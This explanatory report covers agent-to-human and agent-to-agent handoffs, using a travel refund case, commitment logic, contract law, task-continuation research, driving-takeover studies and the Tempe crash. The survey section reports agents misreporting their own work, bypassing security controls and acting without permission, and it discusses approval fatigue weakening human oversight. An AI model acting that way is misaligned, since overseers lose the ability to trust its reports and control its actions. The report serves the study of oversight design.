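latest use = last renewal + lifetime + clock differences and delays

If the last renewal was at 17:09 and the company allows 30 seconds for clock differences and delays, the permission could work until 17:14:30. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the services use a trustworthy clock and the company knows the largest possible error. The supervisor shouldn't assume that the permission ended at 17:10 just because her acceptance did.

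Renewal also helps while nobody has accepted the case. A renewed permission, unlike a fixed 15-minute token, lasts as long as the agent remains in charge, so the agent can still call the customer at 16:55. But if the case system goes down for more than five minutes, the agent loses the permission and may miss the call. A longer permission lifetime makes this less likely but gives a stopped agent more time to act.

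An expired credential blocks only actions that still require it. If the email scheduler checks the agent's credential only when the agent schedules the email at 16:35, the email will still go out at 17:30, even though the credential expired at 17:15. To prevent this, the scheduler has to check again just before sending.

### When the company replaces, copies or restores the agent

The receiver may also be a new version of the same agent. The company might update the agent during the evening, start a second copy because of a storm, or restore an earlier version after a fault. Even if the company has tested each version and trusts it with refunds, it can grant more authority than it intended. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a single ledger that tracks which versions are active and how much authority each one has.

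Copying can multiply a budget. In their example, an agent may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits its predecessor's permission unchanged, the two can spend 200. The total for the copies must instead stay within what the original had left:

budget of copy 1 + budget of copy 2 ≤ original budget − amount already spent

If the travel agent had a limit of 500 dollars for the case and has refunded 200, two copies may refund 300 dollars between them. One could receive 200 and the other 100. The ledger has to shut off the original in the same operation that starts the copies, or three agents could draw on the money.

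Replacing an agent with a new version carries a similar risk. If the company starts the new version first and a crash prevents it from shutting off the old one, both can act on the case. If it shuts off the old version first, a crash may leave neither able to act. Zhu and Wang's ledger transfers authority from the old version to the new one in a single operation, so after a crash exactly one of them holds it. The new version may still have to start up before it can call the customer.

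Restoring an earlier version can bring back authority that has already ended. Suppose the company returns to the afternoon's software at 19:00 because the evening update misreads dates. The restored program may contain an old token and a record of an unspent 500-dollar limit. The program counts as a new version in the ledger even if its code is identical, and it doesn't regain spent money or withdrawn permissions.

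A copy that was offline when the company withdrew the original's permission could start an hour later with a token that looks valid. The ledger therefore records which version each copy came from, and services check that history whenever the copy tries to act. The copy can continue only if the company gives it a grant that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one.

Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in 32 prepared cases, each run in two ways, and passed 16 crash tests. They also connected it to two existing self-modifying agent systems, with one modified version from each. As with the revocation method, the protection covers only actions that pass through the registered services, so a restored agent could still book a room through a forgotten browser session.

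### The hotel email at 17:30

At 17:10 the supervisor takes over and finds a better hotel. The email scheduled for 17:30 tells the first hotel when the guests will arrive and that they need a room without stairs. If it goes out unchanged, that hotel will prepare for people who aren't coming and may charge for the room.

Revoking the agent's access to the scheduler could make matters worse, because the email would stay in the queue and, if only the agent's account could delete it, nobody could stop it. Either the supervisor needs control of the email before the company revokes the agent's access, or the scheduler has to hold the email automatically when the case changes hands.

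For a queue like this, Zhu and Wang require the provider to refuse new messages under the old grant, keep a complete record of those it has accepted, and be able to show what happened to each one. The part of the system that sends the email needs its own check, because refusing new messages doesn't stop an email already in the queue. The company must also find any rule that could create the email again, such as one that sends the hotel a reminder whenever a room hold is about to lapse.

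If the supervisor decides to keep the first hotel after all, the email can go out under her authority, provided that her authority to send it is independent of the agent's and she leaves the email unchanged. If the guests will arrive an hour later than planned, she should delete the old email and write a new one.

She needs an answer early enough to do something about it. At 17:20 she could find any of these situations:

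| Situation | Verdict for the email | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler confirms that it has blocked the email and that no rule will create another | Closed | Sends her own email if the hotel needs one |
| The email is still queued and the scheduler would send it | Not closed | Deletes it or takes it over |
| The scheduler has passed the email to an outside service that offers no way to check or withdraw it | Cannot tell | Phones the hotel before 17:30 |

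If the email has already gone out, changing the agent's permissions won't bring it back, so the supervisor has to send a correction. The handoff contract should give her the details before the email is sent: "An email to the first hotel is scheduled for 17:30 in the company's email system. Hold it when the supervisor accepts the case. She releases, replaces or deletes it by 17:25. If the email system hasn't confirmed the hold by 17:20, phone the hotel."

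If the guests still need the room, blocking the email means the hotel won't learn that they can't use the stairs. The agent no longer has permission to tell the hotel, but the company still has to make sure that the hotel knows.

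## Who owes the work and the promises left unfinished?

Suppose the supervisor accepts the travel case at 16:50 and the company withdraws the agent's permissions a minute later. The agent is no longer allowed to phone the customer, who still expects a call at 17:00. The company still owes the customer what it owed before, because withdrawing a permission only changes who may act on the company's behalf.

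*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for testing agents that act for someone. Under these rules, if a company revokes an agent's authority, a purchase that the other side has accepted still stands, and so does a promise. A case can end with obligations still open, but the company may record it as fulfilled only if it has evidence of the result and someone has met each obligation or validly taken it over. The paper illustrates its method with invented cases, so it doesn't show how often companies get this wrong.

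### Writing a promise down

Researchers on multi-agent systems have long represented promises in a form that software can check. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment by three parties and a condition:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x owes the creditor y the result p. The promise arises in the group G, whose rules apply if x and y disagree. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an eBay seller who has committed to ship some goods. eBay is the group and might penalise a seller who doesn't ship.

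Later versions often leave out the group and add a condition for the debt to arise. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses this form:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor must bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The 17:00 call depends on nothing, so its antecedent is simply "true":

C(travel company, customer, true, someone calls the customer by 17:00)

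Suppose the agent also told the customer that the company would refund 1,200 dollars if a supervisor approved. That promise has a condition:

C(travel company, customer, a supervisor approves, the company pays 1,200 dollars)

Until she approves, the company owes nothing under this promise, although the fare rules may give the customer a separate right to the money. Once she approves, the company has to pay, and it breaks the promise if it never does. If she never approves and the company never pays, the promise expires.

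The promised result has to include a deadline, because otherwise a forgotten call never counts as a broken promise. In an example from Singh's lecture slides, *Commitments* (2019), a customer pays at least 90% of a quoted price within ten days, and the merchant must then ship within five days. If the merchant fails to ship, a further commitment requires a refund within nine days. The travel company could add a similar commitment to text the customer by 17:10 if nobody has called by 17:00.

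These commitments don't depend on what anyone believes. The company still owes the call even if the handoff note omits it and the supervisor has never heard of it. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) count an exchange as complete only when no unconditional commitment remains open. An agent could run this check before a handoff to find promises that need a new holder, but it would have to include conditional promises too. Otherwise it would miss the refund, which is still conditional at 16:50 and becomes due the moment the supervisor approves it.

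### Six ways to change a commitment

Singh's early paper lists six operations on commitments, which Yolum and Singh later express as rules for software. The last column applies them to the call.

| Operation | Who performs it | The 17:00 call |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The agent promises the call for the company |
| Discharge | The debtor | Someone calls the customer in time |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | The company tells the customer that nobody will call |
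| Release | The creditor or the group | The customer says they no longer need a call |
| Delegate | Depends on the version of the theory | The supervisor takes over the call |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The customer asks the company to call their sister instead |

Cancelling and releasing both end the commitment without a call, but only the customer can release the supervisor from it. According to Yolum and Singh, a debtor who cancels usually takes on another commitment as compensation. If the supervisor can't call, she might promise a written answer by 17:15. She shouldn't mark the call "no longer needed" because she is busy, since the customer decides whether it is needed.

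*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* also allows a commitment to be pending, meaning it is suspended and can be reactivated later. A case system that suspends every promise while it looks for a receiver would be wrong to suspend the call, because the customer hasn't agreed to wait.

To transfer the call, the company has to distinguish what it owes the customer from what its own staff and software owe the company. Singh allows for this by treating a group as an agent that can make commitments of its own. Before the handoff there are two commitments:

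- C(travel company, customer, true, someone calls by 17:00)
- C(agent, travel company, true, the agent calls by 17:00)

After the supervisor accepts, the company's promise to the customer is the same as before. Only the internal one has a new debtor:

- C(travel company, customer, true, someone calls by 17:00)
- C(supervisor, travel company, true, the supervisor calls by 17:00)

The versions of the theory differ on who may make this change. Singh's early paper lets the new debtor or the group make it, whereas Yolum and Singh's rules leave it to the old debtor. Under their rules, the agent could give the supervisor a duty she had never agreed to. A handoff avoids this if the agent offers the call and the supervisor has to accept it.

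The versions also treat the old debtor differently. In Yolum and Singh's rules, delegation frees the old debtor by ending the old commitment and creating a new one, but in Singh's slides the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible". Freeing the agent makes sense inside the travel company, because the agent can no longer make the call. If the company passed the case to another firm and freed itself in the same way, the customer could lose their claim against the company they had chosen and have one only against a firm they had never heard of.

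### When the original debtor stays liable

Contract law generally protects the customer from this. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-210* is the state's version of a sale-of-goods rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states have adopted. It lets a party have someone else perform its duty, unless the contract forbids this or the other side has a substantial interest in the original party doing the work. The original party still owes the duty and remains liable for any breach. LibreTexts' *Delegation of Duties*, a business-law textbook, describes the same effect for contracts in general.

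To free the original debtor, the parties need a novation, which replaces an old obligation or one of its parties. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1531*, a California provision, describes a new debtor taking the old one's place "with intent to release the latter". The California Supreme Court requires the party claiming a novation to prove it. If the travel company said that its evening provider now owed the refund, the company would have to show that the customer had agreed to release it from the debt. A message saying "Our partner will take it from here" would be poor evidence of that agreement.

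The international institute UNIDROIT publishes principles for commercial contracts, including contracts for services. Under *Chapter 9* of these principles, a company can transfer an obligation to another company only with the creditor's consent, because the new debtor may be less reliable. The creditor may consent in advance, and the transfer then takes effect when the creditor receives notice of it or acknowledges it.

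Even then, the original debtor isn't necessarily free. Applied to the refund, UNIDROIT's rules allow four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the customer have to consent? | Whom can the customer claim from? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider pays on the company's behalf | No | The company |
| The provider takes on the debt, and nobody specifies what happens to the company | Yes | Either one |
| The provider takes on the debt, with the company in reserve | Yes | The provider first, then the company |
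| The provider takes on the debt, and the customer releases the company | Yes | Only the provider |

If the customer agrees to the transfer and says nothing more, both firms are liable, a default that UNIDROIT (2016) kept from an earlier edition. If the company then has to pay, it can recover the money from the provider. *Transfer of Obligation* (2012), in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, likewise distinguishes replacing a debtor from adding one, but notes that not every European legal system recognises the distinction.

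A customer who releases the original debtor can also lose a guarantee of the debt. If an insurer had guaranteed the travel company's refunds, then under UNIDROIT's rules the guarantee would end with the release unless the insurer agreed to cover the provider as well. The provider would also take over the company's defences. If the customer had paid only 700 dollars for the ticket, the provider could object to a claim for 1,200, just as the company could have.

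A creditor normally can't refuse performance just because it comes from someone else, so the customer has little ground to object if the provider makes the call. The exception is work that is essentially personal. In UNIDROIT's example, a customer can insist that the manufacturer's own specialists maintain a complicated machine. Similarly, if the agent had promised that a particular supervisor would call because she had dealt with the family before, a call from someone else might not be enough.

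These principles cover contracts between businesses, but a traveller is usually a consumer, who has additional protection. A clause deep in the booking terms that records the traveller's advance consent to any transfer may not be enforceable.

### Promises the agent had no right to make

Suppose the agent, whose limit was 500 dollars, didn't mention the supervisor and wrote, "You'll get the full 1,200 dollars back tonight." According to Wang and colleagues, a promise generated by a model becomes a valid commitment only through an agreed procedure that settles, among other things, who owes what to whom, when it is due and how the parties can withdraw.

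This is a good rule for the company's own records, because it stops the evening agent from treating the sentence as permission to pay. But the customer can't see the agent's limit and may already have bought another ticket because of the message.

The common law deals with a similar problem among people by distinguishing two kinds of authority, either of which can bind the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has agreed to. It has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A company that puts an AI agent in its support chat under its own name and lets it discuss refunds gives customers some reason to believe what the agent tells them about refunds.

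Apparent authority can continue after actual authority has ended. The company withdraws the agent's permissions at 16:51, but if the chat window stays open, the agent might write at 16:55 that the company will pay for the hotel. The customer would see no change. The company therefore has to close the chat or announce in it that the supervisor has taken over. It should also tell the hotel, which may have accepted the agent's instructions all afternoon.

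The law is unsettled on how far these rules apply to software, which isn't a legal person. A court can avoid the question by treating the software's output as the company's own statement, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the reduction and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

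British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another.

The case is a limited guide to handoffs. It is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information about a policy and involved no handoff. The tribunal also didn't rely on apparent authority. Still, the decision makes it risky for a travel company to answer a complaint by saying that the agent wasn't allowed to make the promise.

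The supervisor therefore needs the promise in the agent's exact words, the time it was made, and anything the customer has done because of it. From a note that says "Customer expects refund", she couldn't tell whether the customer was hoping for a refund or had been promised one in writing. She then has to honour or correct the promise, preferably before the customer spends money relying on it. If the note marks the promise only as "invalid", she may never contact the customer about it.

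### Finishing work that is half done

Some obligations are only partly met at handoff. Suppose the supervisor approved the refund and the money went out at 17:15, but nobody had sent the customer a confirmation when the evening agent took over. The agent may pay the refund again if it starts from the original request, and the customer gets no confirmation if the agent sees "refund paid" and closes the case.

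Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Do Not Restart*, using a similar example. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model proposes an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment succeeds. Then a second model takes over, and it must send the receipt without paying again or switching to another invoice. The user's confirmation was binding before any money moved, so the second model needs more than a list of completed payments.

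They define a valid continuation σ by three conditions that must all hold:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

The remaining actions have to work from the current state s, preserve the fixed choices and effects F, and meet every open obligation in O. Their system enforces this in the following order:

1. Before the second model proposes anything, software draws up a contract from the original request, the log, the current state and trusted receipts. The contract lists what is fixed, what remains open and which actions are allowed. Nobody can change it during this attempt.
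2. The second model proposes all the remaining steps at once. Where possible, it tries them out on a copy of the environment, so nothing happens in the real one.
3. Software compares the whole plan with the contract and rejects it if it repeats a completed action or leaves an obligation uncovered.
4. The system carries out the plan and checks the real receipt after each step. It reports success only when receipts cover every obligation.

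Checking each action separately would catch a second payment but not a missing receipt, because if the model never proposes sending the receipt, there is no action to check. The contract also has to come before the plan. Otherwise, a model that forgets the receipt in the plan would leave it out of the contract too.

If the model has practised on a copy, the identifiers it saw there may differ from those in the real run. A trial email might be number 88, for example, and the real one number 4,302. The plan therefore refers to "the number on the receipt from the previous step", and the system fills in the actual number during the real run.

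Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks that included retail and airline customer service. A cheap model began each task, and a stronger one took over under a fixed rule. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, the combination solved 70.8% of tasks on average, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did everything, at about a third of the cost. To see which part of the method helped, they added the parts one by one from the same handoff points:

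| How the stronger model took over | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the contract, checking one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the contract and a plan for all remaining steps | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the plan checked in advance and receipts checked afterwards | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The direct takeover did hardly better than the cheap model alone, which solved about 58.5%. Ganz and colleagues saw a similar loss in programming. There, the stronger model could discard the inherited work and start again, but whoever takes over a task can't discard a payment that has already been made.

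The method depends on how well the first model did its part. When Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol, the pair solved five percentage points fewer tasks than Sol alone and still cost 57% as much. In the GPT-5.4-mini test, almost three in ten tasks failed even with every check in place.

An audit also found that the contracts contained 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The other six were changes that the request only implied. Later checks stopped four of these cases, but in the other two the system reported success with work still undone. The system rejected 43 plans before they changed anything, 25 because they left an obligation uncovered, ten because of faulty dependencies between steps and eight because details lacked support. Deng and colleagues don't report how many duplicate payments the checks prevented.

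This method would have difficulty with the 17:00 call because the contract derives its open obligations from the user's original request, and the agent promised the call later. The promise also left no receipt in any tool. The safest remedy is to record each promise as a separate entry when the agent makes it, so nobody has to search the conversation for it later.

If a real action fails or returns the wrong receipt, the system stops without undoing the earlier steps. Any later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state. Likewise, if a payment fails at the travel company, the evening agent should not resume from the 16:40 note, because part of that note may no longer be true.

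### Preventing a second refund

A list of completed effects protects the customer's case only if the sender has an accurate record of what it completed. Suppose the supervisor's software orders the refund at 17:14 and the connection fails before the payments service replies. Without a receipt, the list shows no refund, even though the money may have gone out.

Engineers deal with this by giving the refund a unique request identifier, often called an idempotency key. The sender creates it before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry. The payments service stores the identifier with the result. If a request arrives with an identifier the service has already processed, the service returns the earlier result without paying again.

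| What happened at 17:14 | What the list shows | What happens if the evening agent repeats the request with the same identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No refund | The service pays once |
| The service paid, but its reply got lost | No refund | The service returns the original receipt |
| The service paid and its reply arrived | Refund with receipt | The service returns the same receipt, so the repeat was unnecessary |

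Repeating the request with a new identifier would cause a second refund in the last two cases, so the handoff note must include the identifier of any request without a confirmed result. Recording the identifier also helps when a framework repeats a step after a pause, as some did in Khan's tests, provided that the step doesn't create a new identifier each time.

The identifier has to belong to this refund, not to the agent or its current run, because otherwise the evening agent would automatically get a different one. The service should also refuse any request that reuses an old identifier with a new amount. If the supervisor changes the refund from $1,200 to $700, she is making a new decision, and she first has to find out whether the service carried out the old one.

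The service must save the identifier and the payment in one operation. If it pays first and crashes before saving the identifier, it will treat the repeat as new. Some services also delete identifiers after a time, so a repeat that would have been safe at 17:20 may be unsafe the next morning.

The list of effects is still necessary, because an identifier doesn't reveal that part of a debt is already paid. If the first agent had refunded 500 dollars within its limit, the customer would be owed:

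1,200 dollars − 500 dollars = 700 dollars

The remaining 700 dollars is a separate payment and needs its own identifier. The list should give the booking, amount, recipient, time, identifier and receipt for each payment, so the next holder can do this calculation without relying on a summary.

### When the receiver is another firm

An outside provider that takes over cases in the evening may do the work without owing the customer anything directly. If the provider misses a call, the customer can complain to the travel company, which then has to rely on its contract with the provider. That contract has to name the duties that pass with each case. In most US states, according to LibreTexts, the common law requires parties to delegate duties expressly. A clause that says only "The provider handles evening cases" might let the provider argue that it never took on a promise made in the afternoon.

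The rule on the sale of goods is more generous. Accepting an assignment of "the contract" normally counts as a promise to perform its duties, and Massachusetts law lets either original party enforce that promise. The original party that did not assign the contract may also demand assurances from the new party. A travel company that wants its customers or hotels to have similar rights should write them into its service contract.

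*Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, deals with firms that build and support agents for a client. It suggests that each party's responsibility should depend on how much it controls. On that principle, the provider would pay more of the cost if it wrote the agent's instructions and let the agent promise refunds without a check. The travel company would pay more if it had insisted on that setting against the provider's advice.

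Mayer Brown concedes that this is often hard to apply, because a failure may have several causes. Suppose the provider misses the call while the travel company's case system is down. The firm recommends that a provider in this position promptly report the problem, limit the damage where reasonable, and carry on with unaffected work. It should also investigate whether the outage caused the failure. The outage would be a weak excuse if the provider had the phone number in its own copy of the case.

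Performance targets can discourage good handoffs. Mayer Brown lists the rate of handoffs to people among the measures a contract may use. A provider that earns a bonus for a low rate has a reason to keep cases that its agent should pass to a person. The contract could also measure missed promises and count a timely handoff as a success when the agent lacked the authority to continue.

The client may also need to stop the provider's agent during a dispute. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes clauses that let a client suspend an agent immediately, even if the provider disagrees. Such a clause settles who has authority over the agent, but not who must keep the promises it has made. The clause should also name who takes over the agent's open promises and unconfirmed requests, and require the provider to deliver a list of them immediately.

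Mayer Brown also recommends that the client keep the right to see logs for a reasonable period after the contract ends. A customer may ask weeks later about a promised refund, and without the log the company would have to choose between the customer's version of events and a summary.

### When a new version replaces the agent

Suppose the company updates the agent at 16:45, before the supervisor has accepted the case, so the version that promised the call no longer runs. This makes no difference to the customer, because the travel company still owes the call. But someone inside the company has to determine whether the new version is responsible for making it.

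Wang and colleagues call the software that fills a role its carrier, and they hold that authority and obligations don't transfer automatically when the carrier changes. Singh instead attaches commitments to roles, so an agent acquires them when it takes on the role. The company can combine the two approaches by assigning the call to "the agent on this case" and letting a new version take that role only after a check. For example, a new version that can't use the telephone shouldn't receive the case at 16:45 if a call is due at 17:00.

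Zhu and Wang's ledger can divide an agent's remaining budget between two copies, but the company has to give each promise to exactly one of them. If both copies inherit a promise to telephone a customer, the customer may get two calls with different answers, or each copy may leave the call to the other.

Vague promises are harder to interpret. The old version may have written, "We'll sort out the hotel." The new version could take this to mean finding a room, while the customer understood that the company would pay for it. Asking the old version what it meant wouldn't settle the question, because it might well give a different explanation each time it was run. The supervisor has to go by the words in the log and what the customer could reasonably have understood.

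It is also unclear who should bear the cost if the replacement itself causes the failure. Mayer Brown recommends that client and provider jointly manage material changes to models, instructions and permissions, which lets them check for open promises first. But the supplier of the underlying language model may change it without asking either of them. Neither firm controls such a change, so control can't determine which of them is responsible, and their contract has to settle in advance who pays if the new version fails to keep a promise. The customer can claim from the travel company in the meantime.

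## Can the person who takes over use the authority, and who answers if not?

Suppose a storm keeps the usual supervisor at home, and a colleague from the cruise department accepts the travel case at 16:50. Her role allows her to approve refunds of up to 2,000 dollars, but she has never worked with air fares, her account can't open the fare documents, and the customer expects a call in ten minutes. According to the company's records, she is the only person in charge and has enough authority, yet she can only approve the refund without checking it or leave it alone.

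Much of the evidence on this problem comes from studies of partly self-driving cars, because researchers can measure to a fraction of a second when a person takes control. Studies of people who supervise AI agents are newer and rely mostly on what users report.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

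The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72. The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown, so its members were probably using the time they had. The table shows how much the mean changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
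| The driver has more time before the automation reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| The alert makes a sound instead of only appearing on a screen | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and sound alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

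Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers can take much longer than the average for their group, and that these outliers are the ones who have collisions. They also caution that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who grabs the wheel within a second but steers the wrong way counts as fast.

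### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

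| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but took her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and the pedestrian was now where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and left it to the operator to intervene |
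| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer |

Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The system still didn't brake hard after that second, because it was programmed to do so only when hard braking could prevent a crash altogether.

The 1.2 seconds were less than half the average takeover time in the driving studies, so an operator who relied on the system to recognise the danger would almost certainly have acted too late. The arrangement could work only if she was already watching. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

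She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people watch a system that usually works. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked how operators behaved, although a camera in each car recorded them. It had also switched off the manufacturer's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such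 tests as further contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability for crashes.

### From the road to the office

A travel company can learn little from these times in seconds, because a driver who looks up sees the road at once, while a supervisor has to piece the case together from a note and several systems. The driving studies also stop timing when the driver touches the controls, which is like stopping when the supervisor presses "accept", before she has decided anything.

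Someone who takes over office work also has more time to get help. The refund can wait while she finds someone who knows the fare rules, but a driver who takes over at 45 miles an hour can't pause the car to ask for help.

The findings about attention are more likely to apply, though the driving studies didn't test them on office work. A supervisor who is on another call will probably respond later, as drivers holding a device do, and she may well miss a silent entry in an inbox. Practice should help her too. The Tempe collision suggests that when a company's agent is usually right, a supervisor who has watched it issue a hundred correct refunds may no longer be looking when it gets the next one wrong.

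More time helps only if the supervisor spends it on the case. Drivers with more time took longer to respond, and a supervisor who has until 18:00 might likewise not open the file until 17:50.

### What users notice when agents go wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied agentic delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure from a sample of the posts, then used a language model to search all the posts for them.

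It found 6,623 reports of failures. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignored instructions (13.0%) and departures from an agreed plan (11.5%). In 10.3% of the reports, the agent gave a false account of its own actions, such as claiming to have updated a file that it hadn't touched. Agents took a consequential step without asking in 4.2% of the reports and asked unnecessarily in 1.2%.

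These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of the communities are for people who program or run their own models. On average, the language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified.

For the second part of the study, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice each would be. The failures that users considered most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without permission and misreporting work.

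In a handoff, the supervisor may therefore be worst at catching the errors that matter most. If the agent writes "fare rules checked" in its note without opening the rules, nothing in the note looks wrong. A refund loop that runs for an hour is much easier to spot.

The users also remembered failures poorly. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific case when the researchers first asked for one. Nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apologies, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about that failure said they had experienced it. A company that asks its supervisors once a quarter whether the agent has caused problems will probably get a very incomplete answer.

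Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they judged how noticeable it would be but didn't have to find one. All of them used agents often. People who hadn't experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as harder to notice than people who had experienced it did, so a newcomer like the cruise supervisor may be worse at noticing failures. Experience could also make people too relaxed, since those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again.

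Some users had changed their habits. One no longer trusted the agent's summaries and reviewed the actual file changes before saving them. In the travel case, the supervisor could check the payments service's own record before telling the customer that the money is on its way. Mittal and colleagues recommend organizing records of an agent's work by the user's goals and attaching evidence such as screenshots, because users have to work out what mattered from a chronological log.

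### Approval rates and interruptions

Companies that sell agents can measure how people supervise them in daily use. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent more often but approved fewer steps individually. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter that summarises Anthropic's figures, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

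Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but notes that the product asks for approval of every action by default. Part of the change may therefore come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Either way, users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is closer to the job of the operator in Tempe, and it depends more on the users' attention.

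A person who has to approve every step may start rubber-stamping, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The newsletter gives an approval rate of 93%.

That figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A careful supervisor might refuse all 50, plus 20 harmless ones, and so approve 930. A supervisor who refuses 7% at random also approves about 930, but lets through most of the harmful ones:

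50 × 0.93 = 46.5

Both have an approval rate of 93%. To tell them apart, the travel company would have to mix in test requests that a supervisor should refuse, such as a refund larger than the fare, and make sure the payments service can't execute them. Interruption rates are just as ambiguous, because users may interrupt more often when they pay closer attention or when they give the agent harder work. The users behind these figures also chose to work with an agent, unlike a supervisor working through a queue of other people's cases.

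### The moral crumple zone

In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A control-room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the valve had no power to hold it open. A supervisor is in a similar position when a screen displays "stopped" while the agent's email is still waiting in a queue.

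Tempe is a less clear example. The operator could have prevented the collision if she had watched the road, so she had some control. But Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention. An explanation that stopped at her phone use would be accurate, but the next operator would still have the same task.

There is still a serious argument for naming a person. If no one is named, the travel company, the evening provider and the supplier of the model can each blame another, which is the danger that Tomašev and colleagues see in long chains of delegation. A supervisor who knows she will have to explain a refund has a reason to check it. The customer also gets someone who can correct a mistake, which a general complaints address can't provide.

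This argument assumes that she can ask for the fare documents, refuse the refund or send the case back. Naming her then helps to get a better decision; otherwise it only determines who will take the blame. A company can check whether people in her role have these powers in practice by looking at how often they have refused or returned a case, and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has done so in a year, either every case was sound or refusal isn't a real option.

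It would also help to name the manager who decides each supervisor's caseload and training. The cruise supervisor should answer for a careless decision, but the manager should answer for assigning her a decision she had no means of making well.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. It divides the duty between two organisations.

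Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

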